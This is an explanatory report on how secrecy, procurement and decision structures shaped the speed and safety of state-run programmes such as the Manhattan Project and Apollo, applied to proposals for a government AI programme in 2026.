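# How secrecy, procurement and decision structures affect the speed and safety of state-run technology programmes

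## What a state-run programme is, and how its rules affect the work

In a state-run technology programme, a government sets the goals, supplies the money and makes the main decisions, even if it doesn't employ the engineers. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Later American programmes landed people on the Moon and built the computer network that preceded the internet. Some people now want a government to run a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

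Engineers in such programmes work under rules that they mostly did not write. Officials decide who may know about the work, how to buy what it needs, and who can start, change or cancel it. These decisions can speed up or delay the work by years, and can help prevent accidents or keep them secret.

### Degrees of state control

The state has the most control in a government laboratory, where it owns the building and employs the scientists. The US Naval Research Laboratory, which worked on separating uranium during the war, is an example. The state has somewhat less control when it owns a plant but pays a company or university to run it. The US Army owned the wartime factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, but firms such as Union Carbide and DuPont operated them, and the University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Contractors still operate nearly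 all of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Under contracted development, the government describes what it wants and a company designs and builds it in its own facilities, as the aircraft maker Grumman did with the Apollo lunar module. The government has even less say when it buys a commercial product, because the product already exists and other customers want it too. It has the least say when it buys nothing and only places conditions on private developers, by law or by agreement.

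A state-run programme can include government laboratories, contractor-run plants and contracted development. A government that only buys or regulates is not running a programme, because the company still chooses what to build and when. The distinction is often unclear in practice, since a large enough customer can change a company's plans, and a contractor that knows far more than the officials supervising it may end up making the decisions.

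### Where AI stands in late 2026

Companies build most of the leading AI models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI. Companies also own most of the computing power measured in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which found that their share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but the leading systems show the same shift. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000.

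The US government's part is to test, buy and fund. On testing, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it national policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector". In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). These are about the mildest conditions a government can place on private developers.

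In July 2025 the Pentagon signed up Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Records that The Intercept sued to obtain show how closely the military works with all four (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on its classified networks, but this does not give it control of the companies. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over terms: Anthropic wanted limits on certain uses tied to mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals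 court upheld the label in September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a state-run AI programme. The Energy Department leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It included 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), and the department is already deploying AI agents across its laboratories (Dille, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, 2026).

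In the Genesis Mission, the government sets the goal but depends on companies for much of what it needs to reach it. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven firms have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. One of the mission's main calls for research proposals came to $293 million. The two sums are not directly comparable, because credits are not cash, but it is unusual for suppliers to contribute this much to a state programme.

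### The three instruments

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials choose among three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Confidential is for damage to national security, Secret is for serious damage, and Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage.

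To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is official permission given after a background check. They must also need the particular information for a task. Applying this second rule strictly is called compartmentalisation. For example, a worker at a uranium plant learns how to run the machine but is never told what the uranium is for. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. The government interprets this to include a weapon design that a private physicist works out at home.

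Officials can classify too little or too much, or fail to protect what they have classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, and that Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. Private developers also keep secrets. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 without their training code. A company that withholds code is protecting a commercial advantage and can release the code whenever it chooses. But an engineer who discloses a classified file risks prison, and so cannot resolve a technical doubt by asking a friend at another firm.

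Procurement covers the rules and contracts a government uses to buy research, equipment and services. An agency starts with a requirement, which states what the purchase must do. Suppliers then compete for the work, unless the agency has grounds to choose one directly. The contract sets the price, the terms of use and who pays if costs run over. At acceptance, the agency checks what the supplier has delivered and accepts or rejects it. Delays and dangers can arise at any of these steps. If officials fix the requirement before anyone understands the technology, engineers may spend years working to the wrong specification. If the requirement omits a hazard, the acceptance test will probably omit it too.

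Decision structure means who may start, fund, change and stop the work. One person may hold all four powers, or several bodies may share them. President Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb programme secret, tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, and General Leslie Groves of the Army managed the work. Congress funded it without knowing what the money was for. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what was in effect a blank cheque, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

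The Manhattan Project shows how a programme's rules affect one another. It was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it cost $2.2 billion through 1946. In an open programme, officials would have spent months in hearings over such an overrun. Secrecy spared them those hearings and very likely made the work faster, but it also prevented almost everyone outside the programme from questioning whether the spending, or the bomb itself, was a good idea. Some of this account comes from General Leslie Groves, who directed the project and was not a neutral witness, though other experts agree that Congress was uninformed.

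### Pace and safety

Pace is the time from the decision to build a system to the day it works, so it depends on which decision is chosen as the start. The Manhattan Project took 31 months from Roosevelt's final approval to the first test explosion in July 1945, but nearly six years from October 1939, when the government set up its first Uranium Committee. People who cite the project as proof of how fast a state can move usually count from a later decision. For Apollo, the usual starting point is 1961, when Congress agreed to fund it, and the first landing followed eight years later.

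Safety has four parts:

- **Accidents during development** harm the people doing the work or those nearby. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1.
- **Hazards of the product** come from the finished system when it fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986.
- **Theft** gives the technology to someone else. Soviet scientists learned that plutonium could make a bomb only through espionage in the United States in 1943. With AI the prize would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model.
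- **Harmful use** is damage that the system's rightful owner does on purpose. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was about this.

A rule can improve one part of safety and worsen another. Compartmentalisation limits what a thief can find in any one place, but it can also keep a worker from knowing about a danger in the next room. It is therefore not much use to call a programme "safe" or "unsafe" without saying which part of safety is meant.

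### The programmes that recur

The Manhattan Project was mainly a construction project. It employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, or about one in every thousand Americans, counting only contractors' staff. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so perhaps 500,000 people worked on it in total. Ord (2022) gives these figures in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* and puts the cost of the whole American effort up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of US war spending. (The higher figure of $2.2 billion includes spending to the end of 1946.) Around two thirds of the money was spent on building plants. Oak Ridge accounted for 60% of the total cost, and Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, for 4%. The rules for procurement and construction therefore governed far more of the budget than the rules for scientific research.

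Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, in 1946 to take over the Army's nuclear programme. The commission managed both military and civilian nuclear work until 1974, when Congress divided its functions between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Apollo, the Moon programme of the US space agency NASA, cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973 and achieved six landings. NASA's next major project, the Space Shuttle, was a partly reusable spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011. Two of the five orbiters that went to space were destroyed, killing all 14 people aboard.

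The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. ARPA worked very differently. It had no large plants, and its small staff of programme managers paid universities and companies to pursue risky ideas, including the computer network ARPANET.

### Why comparison is hard

It is tempting to line these programmes up and read off which rules work. The trouble is that the rules were never the only thing that differed. The Congressional Research Service set the two famous successes beside federal energy research, which most observers rate as less successful:

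| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Federal energy research, 1974–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Fiscal years | 5 | 14 | 35 |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more in total than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing, but its peak annual spending was the smallest of the three relative to the economy. It also had several conflicting goals, while the other two programmes had one each. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas energy technology had to sell on a market. In that last respect, frontier AI looks much more like energy research than like Apollo.

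All five major powers in the Second World War (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) tried to build an atomic bomb during the war, and only the United States finished in time. This comparison is a weaker test of programme rules than it seems, because Ord describes obstacles that had little to do with them. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, although the American reactors relied on it. The Soviet Union cut its programme back when Germany invaded. American universities were already strong, and Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe. No country could have bought many more physicists of that quality in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

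Comparing the American programme's early and later years does not solve the problem either. In September 1942 it got Groves as its head and a top-priority claim on scarce materials. Its spending then rose, from $15 million in its first three years to more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Nobody can say how much of the later speed came from any one of these changes.

People also remember successful programmes better than failed ones. Writers often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but far fewer mention the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal venture to support fuel projects too risky for industry, which closed in 1986. Secrecy makes this bias worse, because a government that quietly cancels a secret programme has little reason to tell anybody. No one knows how many secret programmes there were, so no one can work out how often they succeed.

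Ord suggests reading the history of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and warns against using it as a map. That seems right, and it suggests giving more weight to documents that show how a particular rule delayed a piece of work, or how an official overruled a warning, than to a finding that secret programmes were faster on average. Such an average would mean little, because few secret programmes are on record and so much else differed between programmes.

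## How secrecy slows technical work, and what lead it protects

A government keeps technical work secret to stay ahead of a rival, but secrecy also slows its own engineers. The gain depends on how much longer secrecy delays the rival than the programme itself. If it delays the programme by six months and the rival by two years, the lead grows by eighteen months. If the rival steals the plans anyway, the programme has lost six months and gained very little. Officials can measure their own side's delay, at least roughly, but they have to guess at the rival's.

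### Clearing people

An engineer hired for classified work in the United States starts by filling in a long questionnaire and giving fingerprints. Investigators check the answers, and then an adjudicator reads the file and decides. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the agency's latest averages for contractors' new staff:

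| Average days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Deciding whether to grant a security clearance now takes longer than investigating the applicant. A DCSA adviser explained the delay at the March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), the committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified industry. The agency had worked through its backlog of investigations, and the finished files reached the adjudicators all at once. Another official said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end in approval, so nearly everyone in the queue is waiting six to eight months to be approved. The check may deter some people who would have failed it, but they can't be counted because they never apply.

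The wait was much longer after a 2014 data breach at the government's personnel office, when the backlog reached about 750,000 cases and a Top Secret clearance took around two years, according to a speaker at a Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hearing. More recently, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows the government-wide time for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret, falling from 220 days in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 148 days two quarters later. The target is 75 days. The report's figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so they are not comparable with the 243 days above.

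Older figures are even less reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found errors in 86% of the timeliness data it analysed. Much of the data given to Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait for a clearance.

About 80% of workers under vetting can start their jobs after a preliminary decision, while they wait for the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. A preliminary decision may not give them access to the classified files their jobs involve.

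An engineer with a clearance may then have to wait again for access to a particular compartment. The Air Force tried a faster procedure that cut processing times by 60 to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in work that contractors had been unable to bill. These results suggest that much of the wait had been paperwork that protected nothing. A Pentagon official at the NISPPAC meeting promised to argue for the same procedure in the other services.

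Clearances can cause delays even after officials grant them. The government now runs automated record checks on cleared people continuously, and an unresolved alert can stop someone moving to a new contract. The number of alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

These waits could affect the testing of frontier models. President Trump's June order encourages 30 days of early access, but getting a Top Secret clearance takes eight times as long. If part of a test relies on Top Secret information, only people who already have the clearance can do that part.

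### Buildings and networks

A company that handles classified files needs its own facility clearance, and it needs accredited rooms to keep those files on its own site. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that a government agency or a cleared prime contractor must sponsor the company for clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines its structure, managers and foreign ties. Contractors at a March meeting said that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months.

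According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, contracting officers with urgent needs tend to choose suppliers that already have secure rooms, so a new firm without such rooms struggles to win the contract that would justify building them. The federation cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The federation was lobbying for a change in the law, so it had reason to choose a striking number. But the Pentagon evidently sees the same problem, because in September 2026 it announced about 50 mobile secure rooms for suppliers to use. A firm still needs its own facility clearance before its staff can do classified work in one.

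Before a federal agency runs a piece of software, an official must grant an Authorization to Operate, which certifies that the security risk is acceptable. For contractors' classified systems, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) takes 64 days on average, well inside its 90-day limit, but that figure may cover only the easy part of the process. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, looked for government-wide figures on how long authorization takes and found none, either overall or for individual stages. Carroll argues that commercial newcomers lose most time in the first half of the process, which reformers have barely addressed.

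An authorization applies to a particular use, so a different team that wants the same program for a different mission needs a new one. This is because a program that is harmless in a payroll office may be dangerous when it handles raw intelligence. But repairs have to go through the same process. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software, while fixes for known faults were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval. This is one officer's belief, and Carroll does not identify the events. Still, a slow security check could leave a dangerous fault in place.

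Security approvals are a bigger burden for AI models because the models change often. Any replacement for Anthropic's model Claude at the Pentagon must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system "takes months and months and months". Some suppliers are now moving hardware into secure rooms. The Next Web (2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans to run its platform this way, and that the defence contractor Leidos will handle the accreditation.

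If secret data ends up on a drive that is not approved for it, the government owner of the data can order the contractor to destroy the drive. AI developers spread their data over many drives, so a single mistake could be very expensive.

An AI start-up with no clearances would need 12 to 18 months to get them for its building, eight months for its staff and two for its computers. Done one after another, these steps would take about two years. In practice they overlap, so the total depends mainly on the building. Even so, 12 to 18 months is a large part of the 31 months that the Manhattan Project needed after its final approval.

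### Teams that cannot talk

Agencies record how long clearances and inspections take, but not the weeks an engineer spends on a problem that someone in another compartment has already solved, so the delay compartmentalisation causes is much harder to measure.

In an October memo, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that wrong classification "slows innovation by trapping vital data in stovepipes" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). An earlier Air Force notice described frequent over-classification, a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, and hundreds of officials classifying documents with outdated tools. The Pentagon now wants AI to help decide what is secret. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that this could reduce errors but could also produce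 them faster. He also warned that an adversary can piece together a secret from several documents that are harmless on their own.

Work on the atomic bomb shows that one team can miss what another has found. For two years, American scientists did not realise that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted, and the bomb would fizzle. According to Ord, the Americans learned this from British scientists, who had already found both the problem and the solution.

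Something similar happened with uranium enrichment. The Americans developed several methods in parallel, each best suited to a different stage of purification. Nobody realised until very late in the war that the plants should run in series, each passing its product to the next. Ord does not blame secrecy for this, and people in a hurry might have missed it anyway, but an engineer who knows about only one process cannot suggest combining it with another.

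General Groves favoured strict compartments throughout the project. Compartments limit what a spy, or someone who talks too much, can give away. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, obtained permission for open meetings inside the laboratory, where cleared scientists could discuss each other's problems. The argument for the meetings is that nobody could divide the design of the bomb into separate tasks. The physics affected the shape of the explosives, the explosives affected the metalwork, and one group might have the answer another needed.

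The spying record doesn't settle the argument. Ord names four Soviet spies at the project's American sites, three of them at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist, passed on detailed descriptions of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist, knew less and passed on only details of the shaped explosives and the initiator, which starts the chain reaction.

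That seems to support Groves, but the fourth spy, George Koval, was a radiation officer at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge and also passed on details of the initiator. The bomb was designed at Los Alamos, so Soviet intelligence would have wanted people there whatever the rules for meetings. Strict security around the laboratory, with few restrictions on sharing information inside it, still seems better for a problem that nobody can split up. Compartments suit a factory, where workers can do their jobs well without knowing the purpose.

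A secret team can also solve a problem without benefiting from the solution. Between 1969 and 1974, staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ left it unused, and researchers outside government later reinvented and published it. Secrecy could not prevent this because the idea, unlike an atomic bomb, required no uranium or factory.

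### The lead in nuclear weapons

Physicists started the secrecy around the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent application for the idea to the British Navy to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission, Szilard tried to stop colleagues from publishing research on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

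Szilard had more success with Enrico Fermi in the United States, who agreed to withhold the result showing that graphite would work in a reactor. This may have been the most valuable secret of the early war. German scientists had wrongly given up on graphite, so they relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote an Oak Ridge history suggesting that the German effort might have gone differently had its scientists seen the American figures. Luck also played a part, since Soviet scientists openly published work on graphite's properties and the countries that needed it apparently failed to notice.

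Ord gives the dates at which the first five nuclear powers built each kind of bomb:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Years behind | – | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Years behind | – | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |

The date of the first Soviet fusion bomb is debatable, because the 1953 device got most of its energy from fission. The first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955, three years after the American one.

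The United States was the only country with the fission bomb for four years. A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the lead to five or six. On those figures, spying shortened the potential lead by between a fifth and a third.

But the table reflects much more than secrecy. Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Knowing how to build a bomb was clearly not enough, because a country also needed uranium, huge plants and a government willing to pay for them. Those needs, along with later starts, probably explain more of the long French and Chinese delays than American security does.

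### How the secrets got out

In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic programme, noted that the latest documents from Soviet intelligence came to about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether an atomic bomb was feasible. It arrived at about the same time as it reached scientists in the slow-moving American programme.

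In March 1943 Soviet intelligence learned, possibly from Fuchs, that reactors could run on natural uranium. At the same time it received its most useful tip, which was about plutonium. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme two years, and he attributes most of that to the plutonium tip. Without spies, the programme would not have learned about plutonium until August 1945. By October 1945 Fuchs had also supplied very detailed information on the implosion bomb.

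Few of the spies were motivated by money. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to "the good of the world" worked better on physicists. The Soviet Union was an American ally at the time. The United States was sending it vast quantities of goods, and stolen documents left from the same airfield. American officials also agreed to a Soviet request for a kilogram of purified uranium, though they deliberately sent impure metal. A background check that looked for debts would have missed people who thought they were helping an ally.

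Secrecy also gave away information. Early in the war, Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading American physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this. They could perhaps have kept publishing harmless papers under the same names, but someone would have had to spend time writing them.

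Officials drew Soviet attention to a secret by cutting it from the Smyth Report, the public account of the project. Groves commissioned the report because thousands of scientists were about to go home and start talking. It would tell them what they could discuss, and make it easier to prosecute anyone who went further. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. One sentence in the first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. Officials had meant to keep that secret, so they cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and understood that the subject mattered.

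The most important secret was that an atomic bomb would work. Before 1945, any government that tried to build one risked spending a fortune on a weapon that failed. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. No security system could have kept this secret once the United States used the bomb.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Large programmes have more people who might leak. If each of *n* people leaks with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

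1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one person leaks the secret, is 0.001. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 100 people and about 63% with 1,000. To reduce the risk for 1,000 people to 10%, officials would have to find staff who are one-tenth as likely to leak, which probably means slower and more intrusive vetting.

Compartmentalisation can also reduce the damage. If a programme divides the 1,000 people into ten groups of 100 and gives each group a tenth of the secrets, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, but the chance that any particular secret leaks falls to 10%. The chance that all ten groups' secrets leak is close to zero.

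Real leaks are not independent. Soviet intelligence recruited through communist circles, and the same courier, Harry Gold, collected information from both Fuchs and Greenglass. People also differ greatly in how much they know. Four known spies among roughly 125,000 workers is about one in 30,000, a far lower rate than in the example, but that was still too many because two of the four understood the whole bomb.

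### Files and ideas in AI

An AI developer has to protect both its model weights, which are a file, and its training methods, which are ideas that a researcher can take to another company or explain in conversation.

Dividing a file among compartments helps only if no one needs the whole file. A model needs all its weights to run, so a thief who reaches the machine running it can copy them all. A developer therefore gains most by giving very few people and machines access, which is easier for a secret government project than for a company serving millions of customers. A hostile state can also break into a network without recruiting anyone, so the calculation above understates the danger. Moving the weights into sealed rooms would make theft harder but would cause all the delays described earlier.

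A rival that steals a model's weights gets the current model immediately without paying to train it, but may not learn how to train the next one. Stolen ideas help with the next model, but the thief still needs chips, data and time. A country with few chips might therefore prefer to steal weights, while one with plenty might gain more from ideas.

Ord estimates that even a group with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. Ord expects spying to keep working well, while partly accepting that Soviet spying was exceptional because it drew on ideological sympathy that no country may enjoy again. A belief in open technology, Ord notes, could motivate leakers in a similar way. If the estimate is right, a developer that plans to build powerful AI first and then use its lead to make it safe may no longer have that lead.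 Ord concludes that safety research must proceed alongside work on capabilities.

Under the ordinary classification order, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A state-run AI programme could therefore classify its own results, including those of its contractors. To classify research that a university or company funds itself, the government would need a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment they exist, as Restricted Data.

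Mark and Scher think such a law would face serious problems under the First Amendment. It would be a prior restraint, meaning that it would stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Working instructions for making a weapon might meet that test. A paper on training models more cheaply seems much less likely to, since most people who used it would do nothing dangerous. Mark and Scher's doubts are more persuasive because they favour restricting dangerous AI.

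Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms as speech but not model weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that its author, Daniel Bernstein, needed an export licence to publish and teach. A district court agreed that this requirement restrained his speech. The appeals court did not extend protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads, because it does not communicate with people. Weights look more like object code than like a research paper. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

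Courts would probably give academic research the strongest protection and might give commercial research somewhat less. Congress would also have to act first, because an agency's existing powers are unlikely to be enough. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect a clear law before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance.

The weights are thus much easier than the ideas to lock up and to restrict by law. A state-run project could swear its own researchers to secrecy, but if a university team later made the same discovery, the government would have to persuade a judge to block publication.

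## How secrecy affects the discovery of dangers

A programme corrects a hazard when someone who can recognise it sees it and can tell someone who can act. Secrecy can interfere at each step. If experts and workers are in separate compartments, the workers may handle something dangerous every day while the experts who would recognise the danger never visit. Security rules may forbid an expert who does notice from warning the workers. A manager who hears the warning can ignore it more easily if nobody outside the programme will find out.

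Open programmes miss hazards too, so an accident in a secret programme doesn't prove that secrecy caused it. To judge whether it did, investigators need to know whether anybody already had the missing knowledge and, if so, what kept it from the people who needed it.

### Why extra reviewers help

If five reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular error, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 83%.

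The same formula gives the chance of a leak, because everyone who learns a secret might leak it as well as spot a mistake in it. If each reviewer has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, going from one reviewer to five raises the risk of a leak from 0.1% to 0.5%. That increase seems small compared with the benefit of having four more people check for mistakes, although a reviewer who has seen a whole design can give away far more than an ordinary worker can.

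The 83% depends on the reviewers being independent, and they seldom are. People who trained together and use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of all errors lie in an assumption that the whole team shares, so that no member can see them, and that each reviewer finds 60% of the rest. Each reviewer still finds 30% of errors overall, but the team does much worse:

| Reviewers | Chance of finding the error if independent | Chance if half of all errors lie in a shared assumption |
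|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Adding more reviewers who share the assumption can't raise the programme's chance of finding the error above 50%. But if the team of five adds one outsider who doesn't share it and finds 30% of errors of every kind, the chance rises from 49% to 65%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a secret programme can employ many clever people and still miss an error, since the outsider it most needs is the person least likely to have a clearance.

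### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists were studying whether a fission explosion could set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that the heat might also start fusion in the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. If each reaction released enough heat to start more, a single test could spread fusion around the world before the public had heard of the programme.

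Oppenheimer took the problem to a superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending the human race. The physicists immediately did more calculations. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who headed the project's theoretical division, was among those who considered Teller's worry. The group concluded that Teller's assumptions were far too pessimistic and that a runaway reaction was impossible.

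A nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if fusing nuclei in the heated air released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away. Otherwise, the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analysed this balance in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but that the margin shrank as the air got hotter, until losses were only about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air that much would take a bomb far larger than any then planned, and even then another process would remove energy from the gas. The three still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

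They wrote this a year after the first atomic test. Before that test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at Los Alamos on whether it would wipe out life on Earth. But physicists already knew it could not ignite the atmosphere, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The physicists took the danger seriously, put some of their best people on it and got the right answer. But nobody outside the project checked the calculation. Ord points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review. He also worries about motivated reasoning, because the people assessing the danger wanted their country to have the bomb.

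They also knew less about fusion than they thought. Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed that deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, a hundred times more readily than with itself. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), which reports this result, quotes a wartime history that calls the figure much larger than anticipated. This is a different reaction from the one that worried Teller, so the result doesn't undermine the answer about the atmosphere.

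Secrecy would have been a much greater problem if Teller had been right. A German test would have been as deadly as an American one, so the United States would have had to warn its enemy and thereby reveal its own programme. The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be sure of controlling a chain reaction but got no final answer, and neither side could check the other's calculations.

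### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a fusion device called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, equivalent to 6 to 7 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons, which would make the actual yield three times the predicted one.

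The designers' error was to assume that lithium-7 would be inert. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), 40% of the lithium in the device was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a fusion fuel, when hit by neutrons. But fast neutrons from the fusion also broke up lithium-7, which made more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

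The same assumption about lithium-7 made another forecast wrong. *Romeo*, a later test in the series, yielded 11 megatons, which according to *The Black Hole Case* was three times the predicted yield. Checking the Romeo calculation with the same data and the same assumption would not have revealed the mistake.

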